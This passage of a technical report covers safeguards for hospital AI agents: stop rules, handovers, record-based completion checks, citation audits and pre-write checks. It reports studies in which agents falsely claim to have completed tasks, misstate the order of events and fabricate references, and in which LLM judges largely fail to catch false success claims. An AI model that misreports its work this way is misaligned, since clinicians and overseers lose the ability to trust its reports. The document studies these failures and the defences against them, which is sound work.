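PhysicianBench's program has rules for repeated errors, repeated calls and runs without a new call. It also has a rule for batches, the sets of calls that a model sends in one step. This rule stops a run when the same batch appears five times within ten steps, regardless of the order of the calls within it, so it can catch an agent that alternates between two batches.

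These rules are hard to apply in two situations. The agent may be polling legitimately, repeating a search while it waits for the laboratory to release a potassium result. Or it may be repeating a useless search with slight changes, for example by asking for 50 results, then 20, then 100.

| Stop rule | Polling for a pending result | Useless search, reworded each time |
|---|---|---|
| Same error five times in a row | Doesn't fire, because an empty reply isn't an error | Fires only if the search fails with the same error each time |
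| Same call and same output five times in a row | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| Same batch five times within ten steps | Fires if the agent polls for several results at once | Doesn't fire |
| No new call for 15 steps | Fires if no other rule has | Doesn't fire |

Because the rules look for exact repeats, they stop an agent that has a reason to repeat a call but miss one that needlessly repeats it in different words. Such rewording is not rare. *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025), a test of coding agents, found that after about 12 turns, agents increasingly reread the same files and repeated failed calls with only small changes. Some servers also add a new time or ID to each search reply, which makes two empty replies look different unless the software removes it first.

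WARD has a better definition of a repeat. It labels an action as a repeat if the agent returns to the same clinical target without having made progress since the last attempt, even if the action is worded differently. If new evidence justifies going back, WARD records the action separately. Between 14% and 31% of the four models' actions were repeats that brought no new evidence.

A hospital could approximate this label by reducing each search to the patient, the type of record and the clinical code. Searches for 50 and for 20 potassium results would then be the same search. The count of repeats returns to zero whenever a reply contains an item the agent hasn't seen or the server saves a change, so a search over a longer period that turns up older results would count as progress.

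The software can also apply this test to the run as a whole and stop an agent after 15 actions with no new item and no saved change. In the breast cancer case, this rule would have ended the run 16 actions earlier, before the agent asked about the imaginary operation. It could not have stopped the one successful WARD run, because only 12 of that run's 20 actions made no progress. The threshold of 15 is a starting point that a hospital should test on its own logs.

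Polling needs a different solution, because the agent gets no new evidence until the pending result arrives. An ordinary program should do the checking, since it can run the same search without the model. If an agent has taken 20 steps and its history holds 34,000 tokens, checking for a potassium result once a minute for an hour processes at least 2 million tokens. Instead, the agent can state what it is waiting for and by when, and then pause. The program restarts the agent when the result arrives, or alerts a nurse if the deadline passes. Agents then have no reason to poll, so the five-repeat rules no longer interrupt legitimate work.

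### Choosing a step limit from successful runs

A step limit is still necessary as a last resort, since an agent can keep finding new items and never finish. GPT-5.5, the best agent on PhysicianBench, averaged 41.9 tool calls per task. The Charité agents averaged between 8.8 and 13.0, depending on the model and safeguards. The Charité study's limit of 40 calls would probably cut GPT-5.5 off in many PhysicianBench tasks, but a limit of 100 would let a Charité agent run for about ten times its normal length. By the formula above, that agent could process 7.8 million tokens on a task that usually takes about 110,000.

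The limit also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged only 16.2 calls on the same PhysicianBench tasks. Safeguards also raise the number of calls, because the agent tries again after each block. MiniMax M3's average rose from 9.0 to 12.2 calls when Eminovic and colleagues added their rules and LLM checker. A hospital therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of task and should recalculate it after changing the model or the checks.

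The calculation should start with runs that the record shows to be complete, not runs that the agent reported as complete. Suppose a hospital has logs of 200 such runs of the potassium task. The typical run took 9 calls, 198 runs took no more than 20, and the longest took 26. A limit of 20 would have cut off two completed runs, or 1%. A limit of 30 would have cut off none, but it uses about 400,000 more tokens each time an agent loops until it reaches the limit. If one run in 50 does that, the average increase is about 8,000 tokens per run, which is worth using to avoid abandoning one patient's task in a hundred. Even so, the limit of 30 may not be harmless, because 200 runs without a cut-off are compatible with a true cut-off rate of up to about 1.5%.

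The average would be a poor limit, since it can cut off nearly half of all good runs. A hospital can test a proposed limit on its old logs without running the agent again. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue et al., 2026) compares stopping rules for coding agents this way. The limit doesn't change anything the agent receives until the limit takes effect, so the logged run up to that point shows exactly what a limited run would have done. For this test, the logs have to include the state of the record after each step.

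Logs can mislead if an earlier limit was too low, because they will be missing the long runs that would have succeeded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes coding runs with a limit of 60 turns. When the researchers repeated the 112 runs stopped by this limit with a limit of 120, 108 of them finished. In WARD, however, agents completed no more cases when the limit was raised to 60 actions, even though a scripted solution needed at most 38. The coding agents were still working when the limit stopped them, while the WARD agents were mostly stuck. Before raising a limit, a hospital should check whether the last ten or so steps of the stopped runs produced anything new.

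Agents should also see how many calls they have left. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added a count of used commands to every tool reply, because without it agents tended to use all their commands exploring and submit nothing. In the potassium task, a warning five calls before the limit would give the agent a chance to place the order it has been preparing. The software's own read-backs shouldn't count towards the limit, or a system that checks more would run out of calls sooner.

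### What a stop must leave behind

Stopping the agent can itself cause a partial write. If the limit takes effect after the agent has ordered the repeat test but before it has ordered the potassium, the record looks as though somebody is treating the patient. The software should therefore let any request already sent finish or time out, read back every write without a confirmed outcome, and only then hand the task over.

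The handover should come from the software's log of writes, not from the agent's memory. In one WARD case, GPT-5.6 Terra had surgery performed before the biopsy result was available. The agent read the result afterwards and stated that the surgery had followed the confirmation of cancer. A doctor relying on that summary would not know that the steps had happened in the wrong order.

For the potassium task, a handover might look like this:

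| Intended write | State | What the doctor needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat potassium test, 17:00 | Saved, and a read-back found it | Nothing, unless the treatment plan changes |
| Potassium, 40 mEq | Unknown, after a timeout at 13:02 and two read-backs that found nothing | Check with the pharmacy before ordering again |
| Progress note | Not saved | Write the note |

The message should also include the patient's name and date of birth, the potassium value with its sample time, and the reason for the stop. "Stopped after 15 actions without new information" is more useful to a doctor than "error". If a safeguard blocked a draft, the doctor needs to see the draft and the reason it was blocked, because the block may have been wrong, as it was for MiniMax M3.

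It also needs a named recipient, such as the doctor on duty for that ward, because everyone may assume that someone else has read a message sent to a shared inbox. Eminovic and colleagues note that clinicians often fail to acknowledge notifications of critical results. The software should keep the task open until the named person accepts it, and call the next person on the list if nobody accepts within a set time, which might be 15 minutes for a low potassium. Until someone accepts the task, no agent should restart it, because that could duplicate the order.

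### Agents that report success after failing

An agent that stops early and reports success is harder to spot than one that loops, because it looks the same as an agent that has finished. The largest count of such reports comes from customer service, not from hospitals. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs in which agents built on eight model families served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A program compared the final state of the company's database with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed this test. In 616 of them, or 36%, the agent told the customer it had done the job. In 753 it admitted failure or passed the customer to a human, and in the rest its message was ambiguous.

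Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". A human check of 200 runs agreed with this method 91.5% of the time. The count may still somewhat overstate invented actions, because a run also fails if the agent did what it said but got another part of the task wrong.

The rate ranged from 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Step-by-step reasoning didn't prevent this in the Qwen model, which generated reasons why the action must have worked instead of checking the database.

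If the agents also reported success in all 8,146 runs that did succeed, about 7% of their success messages were false. A clinician who saw only these messages would soon learn to trust them, because most would be true.

#### LLM judges and simple classifiers

The usual way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the log and judge whether the task is complete. Advani tested five such judges with several sets of instructions and measured their AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65, even when given the full task description with the expected actions.

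The judges tended to rate runs with a confident closing message as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what the agent had done. All five judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. LLM checkers did much better in Ghafouri's wrong-patient test, but there the log contained a wrong number for them to find. A false claim of completion is harder to spot because the checker has to notice that an order is missing.

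Advani trained classifiers that simply count words and word pairs, and they did better than the LLM judges. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in their training data, and they take about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for an LLM judge. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%.

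Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, however. In 1,000 runs that end with a success message, about 70 of the messages would be false. Staff would review 100 flagged runs, find about 50 of the false messages and miss about 20. Flagging twice as many runs would catch 89% of the false messages, but more than two thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

The classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of the field they were trained on. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.70 or lower. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field, the simplest classifier recovered to 0.83. A hospital would have to collect its own examples and label them by comparing each message with the record. Once its software can make that comparison automatically, the classifier adds little for tasks that end in a write.

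#### Runs that only read

Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Agents end a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whether or not they had completed the task. The other two sometimes reported failure, but still wrote "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (76%). The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o, so current agents may do better.

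A typical false success in AppWorld consisted of many requests to read data, no request to change anything, and then a claim to have finished. One prompt for the LLM judges stated that reading alone can't complete a task that requires a change, but GPT-4o's AUROC rose only from 0.39 to 0.54. A program can apply the same rule without error by counting the writes. In the potassium task, if the log contains no accepted request to create an order, the agent hasn't ordered anything.

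#### When a second party can check

False claims were much rarer in the telephone company's tasks, occurring in 15 of 442 failed runs (3%), compared with 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could also act on the system and see whether the fault was gone. An agent may plausibly make fewer false claims when the other party can contradict it at once. But the telephone tasks differed in other ways, and Advani had only one set of tasks of this kind, so the study doesn't establish the cause.

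Clinicians are often in the position of the airline's customers. A doctor who reads "potassium ordered" could check the order list, but the message gives them no reason to, and the patient can't check at all.

### Closing a task only on the state of the record

None of the detectors that read text is reliable enough to decide whether a task is finished, and for most writes there is no need to guess. The record either contains the potassium order or it doesn't. The agent's statement that it has finished should therefore start a check, not close the task:

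1. At the start, the software stores what the record must contain at the end. For the potassium task, this is a potassium order at the dose that the dosing rule gives, an order for a repeat test, and a note, all for the right patient.
2. When the agent reports that it has finished, the software reads the record and compares each item, including the drug, dose and date. It also looks for writes that the task didn't call for.
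3. If everything matches, the software closes the task and writes the final report from the record.
4. If an item is missing, the software names it and returns the task to the agent once. If the item is still missing afterwards, or its state is unknown, the task stays open and goes to the named person.

Some tasks correctly end without an order. If the latest potassium is 4.2, the task should end with a recent result above the threshold and no new order. The software should store that result's ID as the reason for closing the task. Otherwise, a correct decision not to treat looks the same as an agent giving up.

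Each kind of task needs its own definition of "finished". In the Charité study, a rule rejected any claim about a task's status that had no defined check, and it blocked many correct completion reports. Nobody can list every order in advance for open-ended work such as a specialist's treatment plan, but a language model could extract each action the note describes as done or planned, and an ordinary program could look for the matching order. This would catch an output gap, but not a referral that the agent left out of both the note and the orders.

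Checking the record can't catch every error. More than half of the serious errors in the Charité study arose at the completion report, often because the agent hadn't asked for a clarification that the case required. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that a human confirm before a task is closed. If the software has already compared the orders, that person can concentrate on whether the plan makes sense.

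Checking the record can also show that a run is complete, so the software can end it. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents ran an average of 18 more commands after their own tests first passed. With one of the two agent programs they studied, the agent ended up submitting the version it had when the tests first passed in at least 80% of those runs. A rule that stopped the agent once the same version had passed twice cut the cost by 23% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point, although the study couldn't rule out a larger loss. In a hospital, an agent that keeps going after its orders are saved can also place an order that nobody asked for. The software can prevent this by removing the agent's write access as soon as every required item is confirmed.

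## Audits of the references agents give

A read-back can confirm that the server saved an agent's note, but not whether its cited sources exist or support it. Recent audits suggest that models rarely invent a source when software gives them the text to cite. More often, they cite a real source that supports only part of the statement it's cited for.

### Literature references and chart references

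An agent can cite medical literature, such as an article or guideline, or an item in the patient's own chart. Both kinds of reference can fail in the same four ways:

| Failure | Medical literature | The patient's chart |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | An article that no journal published | A potassium result that the laboratory never issued |
| The source is real but a detail is wrong | The right article with the wrong PubMed number | The right result with the wrong sample time |
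| The source is real but doesn't support the statement | A guideline on high potassium, cited for the treatment of low potassium | A drug order, cited as proof that the patient took the drug |
| The source is no longer valid | A retracted trial or a replaced guideline | A result that the laboratory later corrected or withdrew |

A wrong detail matters less in a reference to an article than in a reference to a patient's chart, where one wrong digit can lead to another patient's result. A clinician can still find an article if the reference gives the wrong page number. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test in cardiology, therefore corrects such references and doesn't count them as hallucinations.

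### SourceCheckup, the early benchmark

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, introduced SourceCheckup, an automated audit developed mainly at Stanford. A journal version followed in 2025. The original audit worked like this:

1. GPT-4 wrote a question from each of 1,200 web pages. The pages came in equal numbers from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, the UpToDate reference for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
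2. Five AI systems answered the questions and listed web addresses as sources.
3. GPT-4 split each answer into single statements, and software downloaded the cited pages.
4. GPT-4 compared every statement with every page cited in the same answer. A statement counted as supported if at least one page supported it.

Three doctors checked 284 of these comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, while pairs of doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average.

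GPT-4 with web search performed best. Nearly all its links worked, but its sources supported only 69.4% of its statements, and only 54.3% of its answers had support for every statement. Without search, 69% of GPT-4's links worked and its sources supported 42% of its statements.

The unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. GPT-4 with search made about 6.2 statements per answer, so if each had an independent 69.4% chance of support, only about 10% of answers would have had full support (0.694^6.2 ≈ 0.10). The actual share was higher, partly because more than 20% of the answers cited nothing. If those answers were of average length, they contained about two thirds of the unsupported statements. Software can detect an answer with no citations without reading any sources.

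The other failures are harder to catch. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by members of the same team, describes an answer that recommended 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type. The cited page covered only biphasic defibrillators, which use less energy. The link worked and the topic looked right, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the statement with the page.

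### Current models citing from memory

These GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models still invent references when they work from memory. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) turned off web search and asked each of three models for ten references on each of ten topics in neurological intensive care. Two specialists then looked up all 300 references.

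In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) tested a more typical set-up, in which ChatGPT could search the web but did not have to. Five medical students each asked it the same 70 questions, based on orthopaedic guidelines. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) told models to give a PubMed number for every claim about rare nerve and muscle diseases.

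| System | Access to sources | References checked | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 100 | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | None | 100 | 27% |
| Grok-4 | None | 100 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 577 | 5.9% |
| ChatGPT-5 | Optional web search | 2,736 | 7.1% |

The last column can't be used to rank the models, because the audits used different questions and definitions. Bernstein and colleagues counted a study as fabricated if PubMed didn't list it, although some real studies aren't in PubMed. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* gives books and guidelines the lowest score, the same as articles that don't exist.

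Claude Opus 4.6's low rate is especially misleading because only 15.3% of its PubMed numbers belonged to papers on nerve and muscle disease, while 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields. PubMed holds tens of millions of records, so a made-up number often matches an existing one. A check that only tested whether the number exists would have passed 94% of these references.

ChatGPT-5's references also had many smaller errors. Only 49.3% were correct in every detail, and 8% of answers had a fully correct reference list. The PubMed ID was wrong in 37% of references, sometimes by a single digit, and some references merged the titles of two similar studies. Bernstein and colleagues didn't record when ChatGPT searched the web, so these errors may come mostly from answers written without a search. They also didn't test whether the cited articles supported the claims.

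A missing identifier is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated. In the audit by Seifi and Seyfi, 54% of the fabricated references lacked an identifier, but so did 14% of the accurate ones. Three fabricated references had an identifier that resolved, so software must also compare the reference's title with the title of the work the identifier leads to.

### Tools that search before they answer

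Fabricated references seem much rarer in tools built around a medical search. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested answers about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, but judged 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references to be fabricated. In 34 of its 40 references, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned guidelines in general terms. This mostly kept it from inventing articles, but software can't look up references that vague.

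In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts also rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for source quality and ease of verification. This held in an analysis limited to OpenEvidence users, who may favour a tool they already know. These ratings don't measure what share of statements the sources support.

Systems that search the web can still cite pages that don't support their statements. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google and studied its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. They used HallOumi, an open model that tests statements against sources. After correcting for HallOumi's errors, they estimated that a cited page supported 56.7% of the statements with citations, give or take about 12 percentage points. One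 Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

The share of Overviews that cited no sources rose with the risk of the question, from 6.4% for low-risk questions to 17.6% for high-risk ones.

Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an answer and the answer's score for accuracy and completeness on physician-written criteria. One possible reason is that the system writes the answer first and finds citations afterwards. A source check can therefore show a clinician where a statement comes from, but not whether it is good advice.

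### Exact quotes that prove only part of the claim

Hospitals can give an agent a fixed set of approved guidelines and require an exact quote for every claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way on 222 questions written from four American guidelines. Each question came with relevant sections of the guidelines. Software checked whether each quote appeared in the source, allowing for small differences in formatting. A judging model then decided whether the quotes supported every part of the claim.

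| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Claims supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but often too little. For example, it wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quote covered the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Details missing from the quote, like this one, made up 347 of its 401 shortfalls. Another 40 made a recommendation sound stronger than it was in the source.

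For the last column, a model searched for the missing evidence in the sections that the first model had already read. It found enough to raise Opus 5's result from 37% to 85%. The same model also decided whether the evidence was sufficient, so these figures may be somewhat too high. Even so, software should look for a better quote before deleting a claim, because deleting every claim with an incomplete quote would probably remove a lot of sound guidance.

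Shorter sentences should also help. Among Opus 5's claims with an exact quote, 59% of those under 25 words had full support, compared with 28% of those with 35 words or more. Zhang and colleagues also found that most models did better when told that the quotes must support every point. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* checks an answer one fact at a time, which helped smaller models more than larger ones. This matters to hospitals that run a small model on their own computers.

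### References to the patient's own chart

Audits of chart references are much rarer. Kazemzadeh and colleagues propose linking each statement in a chart summary to the items it is based on, but haven't tested this. Ahmed and colleagues cite one encouraging result from VeriFact, which automatically checks statements against the EHR and agreed with clinicians 92.7% of the time.

Chart references should be easier to check than literature references, because every FHIR item has an ID and most clinical items also identify the patient. The agent's software can log the ID of each item the agent reads and reject citations to any other item. This check would catch an invented result, but the agent could still misread a real one.

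In an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, attaching PubMed numbers to source text kept GPT-4.1 from inventing references but did not ensure that the references supported its claims. When they gave the model passages from medical sources without the numbers, it produced no verifiable citations. When they gave it facts from overlapping sources with the numbers attached, all 203 numbers it cited were real and from the right field. But in a sample of 200 claims, the cited abstract directly supported only 53%. Nearly all the rest were on topic but went beyond the abstract, though the full article may have supported some of them.

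When an agent states that something didn't happen, for example that nobody has given the patient potassium since 06:00, it should cite the logged search, because it has no single item to cite.

### The source check as an algorithm

The software should first list the note's factual statements and the citations attached to each, and mark any statement that needs a source but has none. It then takes each citation through these steps in order:

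1. *Resolve the identifier.* For an article, the software looks up its PubMed number or DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. For a chart item, it reads the item by its FHIR ID and confirms that the agent read it during the run. If the lookup times out, the citation remains unchecked.
2. *Match the title or patient.* The software compares an article's title, first author and year with the official entry, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For a chart item, it compares the patient reference with the one stored at the start of the task.
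3. *Check the date and version.* PubMed labels retracted articles, so software can look for that label. For guidelines, the hospital needs its own list of current editions. For a chart item, the software checks the status, the latest version and the age of the sample.
4. *Find the evidence.* The software searches the source for the agent's quote. For a laboratory result, it compares the test, number, unit and sample time with those in the note.
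5. *Test the support.* A judging model receives the statement and the passage, and decides whether the passage supports every part of the statement.

The first four steps are exact lookups. Only the fifth needs a judging model, and a statement such as "potassium was 3.1 mmol/L at 06:00" can skip it because the fourth step is enough to check it.

The lookups have to come first because a judging model can't tell from a reference alone whether the source is real. Ahmed and colleagues found that LLM judges accepted fabricated citations when they had no outside data to check against.

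The third step needs to be separate because a quote can be exact, support the statement and still be out of date. The guidelines Zhang and colleagues used included a 2019 one on preventing heart disease and newer ones on blood pressure and cholesterol. An agent could quote the 2019 guideline accurately on a point that a newer one has changed. None of the audits above counted retracted or replaced sources, so they don't show how common this failure is.

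#### How often the judging model is wrong

| Judging model or system | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, used by Wu and colleagues | Majority of three doctors, 284 comparisons | 88% agreement |
| HallOumi, used by Agnoli and colleagues | Human coders, 100 statements | 81% agreement |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, used by Zhang and colleagues | Two researchers, 70 claims | Kappa of 0.86 and 0.81 |
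| VeriFact, cited by Ahmed and colleagues | Clinicians, statements about the EHR | 92.7% agreement |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The two researchers had a kappa of 0.85 with each other, so DeepSeek's judgements matched theirs about as closely as the two researchers' judgements matched each other.

Overall agreement doesn't show whether a judge tends to miss unsupported statements or flag supported ones. HallOumi caught 30 of the 33 statements that the human coders considered unsupported, but it also flagged 16 of the 67 they considered supported, so about a third of its 46 flags were false alarms.

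That share would be much higher in a well-sourced note. If 5 of 100 statements lacked support and HallOumi's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 27 flags, of which only four or five would be correct. A hospital that withheld an order after every flag would mostly delay good orders. When the judging model flags a statement, the software should therefore search for better evidence before it blocks anything.

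Comparing the wording of a statement with that of its source cannot replace a judge. In *Evidotes* (2026), a tool that adds scientific evidence to online health posts, a doctor reviewed 20 citations flagged for low text similarity and found 11 correct. The method can also miss serious errors, because "40 mEq" and "400 mEq" look almost the same.

#### What to do when a step fails

| Failed step | Literature reference | Chart reference |
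|---|---|---|
| Identifier doesn't resolve | Search by title and correct the identifier, or remove the citation if no article matches | Search the chart again, and remove the statement if the item isn't there |
| Title or patient doesn't match | Search by title, and remove the citation if no article matches | Read the item again, then withhold the write and ask a person if the mismatch remains |
| Source is retracted, replaced or out of date | Retrieve the current source and rewrite the statement | Retrieve the current value and recalculate the order |
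| Quote or value doesn't match | Retrieve the passage again and correct the quote | Correct the value and everything calculated from it |
| Passage doesn't support the whole statement | Search the rest of the source, then narrow the statement or mark it as unsupported | Search the chart for better evidence, then narrow the statement or mark it as unsupported |

When the software removes a citation, it should mark the statement as unsourced. Otherwise, readers can't tell that the statement's reference failed the check.

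The software should also withhold any order that depends on a statement it has removed or marked as unsupported. To do this, it needs a list of the statements each order depends on. The potassium order depends on the patient's identity, the latest potassium value, the dosing rule and whether the patient has already received potassium. It doesn't depend on a background sentence about why potassium matters, so a bad reference for that sentence shouldn't delay treatment.

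### Citation precision and recall

Two measures can summarise how well a note uses its sources. *MedCite* (2025), a system for generating and evaluating medical citations, also uses precision and recall. They can be defined as follows:

*citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements that need a source*

*citation precision = citations that support at least part of their statement ÷ all citations*

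Suppose an agent's note on the potassium task contains these ten statements:

| Statement | Citations | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Potassium was 3.1 mmol/L at 06:00 | Laboratory result | Supported |
| 2. Magnesium was 0.8 mmol/L | Laboratory result | Supported |
| 3. Creatinine was normal yesterday | Laboratory result | Supported |
| 4. The patient takes a diuretic at home | Hospital drug order | Not supported, because the order doesn't show home use |
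| 5. Yesterday's heart tracing was normal | Tracing report | Not supported, because the report belongs to another patient |
| 6. The patient has no drug allergies | None | No source |
| 7. The patient has had no potassium since 06:00 | None | No source |
| 8. The rule is 10 mEq for each 0.1 mmol/L below 3.5 | Hospital protocol and a journal article | Supported by the protocol, but the article doesn't exist |
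| 9. The dose is therefore 40 mEq | Laboratory result and hospital protocol | Supported by the two together |
| 10. Low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm | Guideline and a review article | Supported by both |

Six of the ten statements have full support, so recall is 60%. Eight of the note's 11 citations support their statements, so precision is about 73%. If the software deleted the three bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 60%.

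Published audits don't always count uncited statements. The 56.7% support rate for Google's AI Overviews covers only cited statements that HallOumi could check. If the Overviews' uncited factual statements count as unsupported, the rate falls to about 40%. SourceCheckup counted statements without sources, but it treated a statement as supported if any page cited in the answer supported it, even a page cited for something else.

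Neither measure shows whether the order is safe. If the agent fixed statements 4, 5 and 6, recall would reach 90%, but the order would still depend on statement 7. The software should withhold the order and search the records of doses given. If a complete search finds none, the agent can cite that search, and the order can proceed if its other checks pass. If the search finds a dose, statement 7 is false, and the patient needs a new potassium test before the order can proceed.

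## Controlled comparisons of checks placed before each write

An order can cite real, current sources and still be wrong, so software also needs to test the action itself before the agent carries it out. It can do this with rule checks, an LLM checker or both. Eminovic and colleagues compared these options at the Charité hospital in October 2026. Using both cut serious errors by about a third, but about two thirds of the actions blocked were correct.

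### Three set-ups and 1,638 runs

The study used 48 invented patient cases, 16 for each of three radiology tasks. In the first task, the agent recorded a scan's findings and whether the treating team knew about them. In the second, it prepared the radiology part of a draft for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment. In the third, it updated the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

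Forty-three of the cases also had a second version with a misleading statement in an outside document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. This made 91 versions in all. Six agents attempted every version in each of three set-ups:

- *Permissions only.* The software checked access rights, the format of each entry and whether everything in it belonged to one patient.
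- *Rule checks added.* Eleven fixed rules tested each proposed action. They checked, for example, that a cited report existed, was the current version and belonged to the right examination. A claim that somebody had passed on a finding needed a documented event behind it.
- *LLM checker added to the rules.* Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google that ran on the hospital's own server, compared each proposed action with all the documents the agent could open. It looked for overstated certainty, wrong timing and contradictions between sources.

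All agents had the same instructions, which told them to preserve any uncertainty in the source and to file a request for clarification when the documents didn't settle a question. The study therefore measured what the checks add to a good prompt.

For each case, three radiologists agreed in advance which statements were allowed, required or ruled out, and how serious the typical error was. A program then scored every saved statement against this list. A serious error was one that could immediately affect the patient's care, such as recording the wrong side or wrongly excluding a finding.

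| | Permissions only | Rule checks added | LLM checker added to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a serious error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| 95% interval | 12.7% to 26.2% | 11.0% to 22.3% | 8.0% to 18.4% |
| Serious errors without a misleading document | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| Serious errors with a misleading document | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |

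The intervals in the table overlap because some cases were much harder than others. Comparing the set-ups within each case removes much of that variation:

| Comparison | Change in serious errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against permissions only | −2.8 points | −6.1 to 0.5 |
| LLM checker added to the rules | −3.5 points | −6.3 to −0.7 |
| Both against permissions only | −6.2 points | −9.5 to −3.0 |

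The first interval includes zero, so the rules alone may have had no effect, although the researchers did find an effect with a second statistical model. The evidence for using both checks together is stronger, and the result held when they excluded any one agent.

These figures come from an exploratory analysis that pooled all six agents. The researchers had planned to analyse each agent separately, and in that analysis every agent's interval for the change in serious errors included zero. With 48 cases, they expected to measure each agent's change only to within about nine percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect a three-point change.

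The choice of agent mattered more than the checks. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a serious error in 7.3% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Even with both extra checks, the other five agents made a serious error in 11.5% to 17.7% of runs, more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did without them. Another Claude model helped draft the cases, which may have given Claude Sonnet 5.5 an advantage, though the radiologists revised every case.

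### Why misleading documents got through

The agents made 502 serious errors across all runs, 45% when writing to the record and 55% when reporting the task as complete. None occurred while they were reading, partly because only a saved statement or a claim of completion could count as an error.

In some runs where the agent failed to request clarification, it mentioned the open question in its closing message but never sent it to anyone. Treating these cases as less serious lowered Gemma-4-31B's error rate as an agent with permissions only from 21.9% to 8.3%. That treatment is fair only if someone reads the closing message. A hospital could avoid the problem with software that turns each open question in the message into a request to a named person.

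Agents opened the misleading, altered document in 83% of the runs that contained one. The share was the same whether or not a serious error followed, so overlooking the document doesn't generally explain the errors. Of the 268 serious errors that agents wrote into the record in these runs, 156 (58%) cited the altered document as a source. MiniMax M3 was an exception, as it often made its errors without opening the document.

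Two cases suggest which kinds of misleading statement are most dangerous. In one, an outside report called a mass on the adrenal gland a probable adenoma, which is benign, while the department's own report called it atypical and recommended further tests. Agents opened the outside report in 11 of 12 runs, and none adopted its conclusion. In the other, a family doctor's letter said that, according to the patient, a recommended MRI had been done elsewhere and was normal. No report was available, so the agent should have left the question open and asked. Four of the six agents made a serious error when only permissions were checked, and three still did when both checks were used.

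A likely reason for the difference is that the department's own report contradicted the first statement, while nothing in the record contradicted the second. In the potassium task, the equivalent would be a referral letter that describes the patient's low potassium as long-standing and harmless, which an agent might repeat and then close the task without an order.

### One blocked action, from proposal to revision

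A case with a growing lung nodule shows how the two checks can work together. A CT scan in March found a 12 mm nodule, and the radiologist recommended another scan in three months. In June the nodule measured 17 mm, and the new report recommended a biopsy. In a letter dated September, the family doctor wrote that, according to the patient, the nodule was stable.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 read all of this in seven calls and then tried to update the follow-up status:

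1. The agent proposed to record that the nodule had grown, that the recommendation had changed and that the work-up was complete. A rule blocked the entry because the March report belonged to a different examination from the statement that cited it. The LLM checker also objected, because the agent had supported "complete" with a quotation that didn't appear in the June report.
2. The agent corrected the citation and the quotation but still recorded the work-up as complete. The LLM checker blocked this too, since the June report recommended a biopsy.
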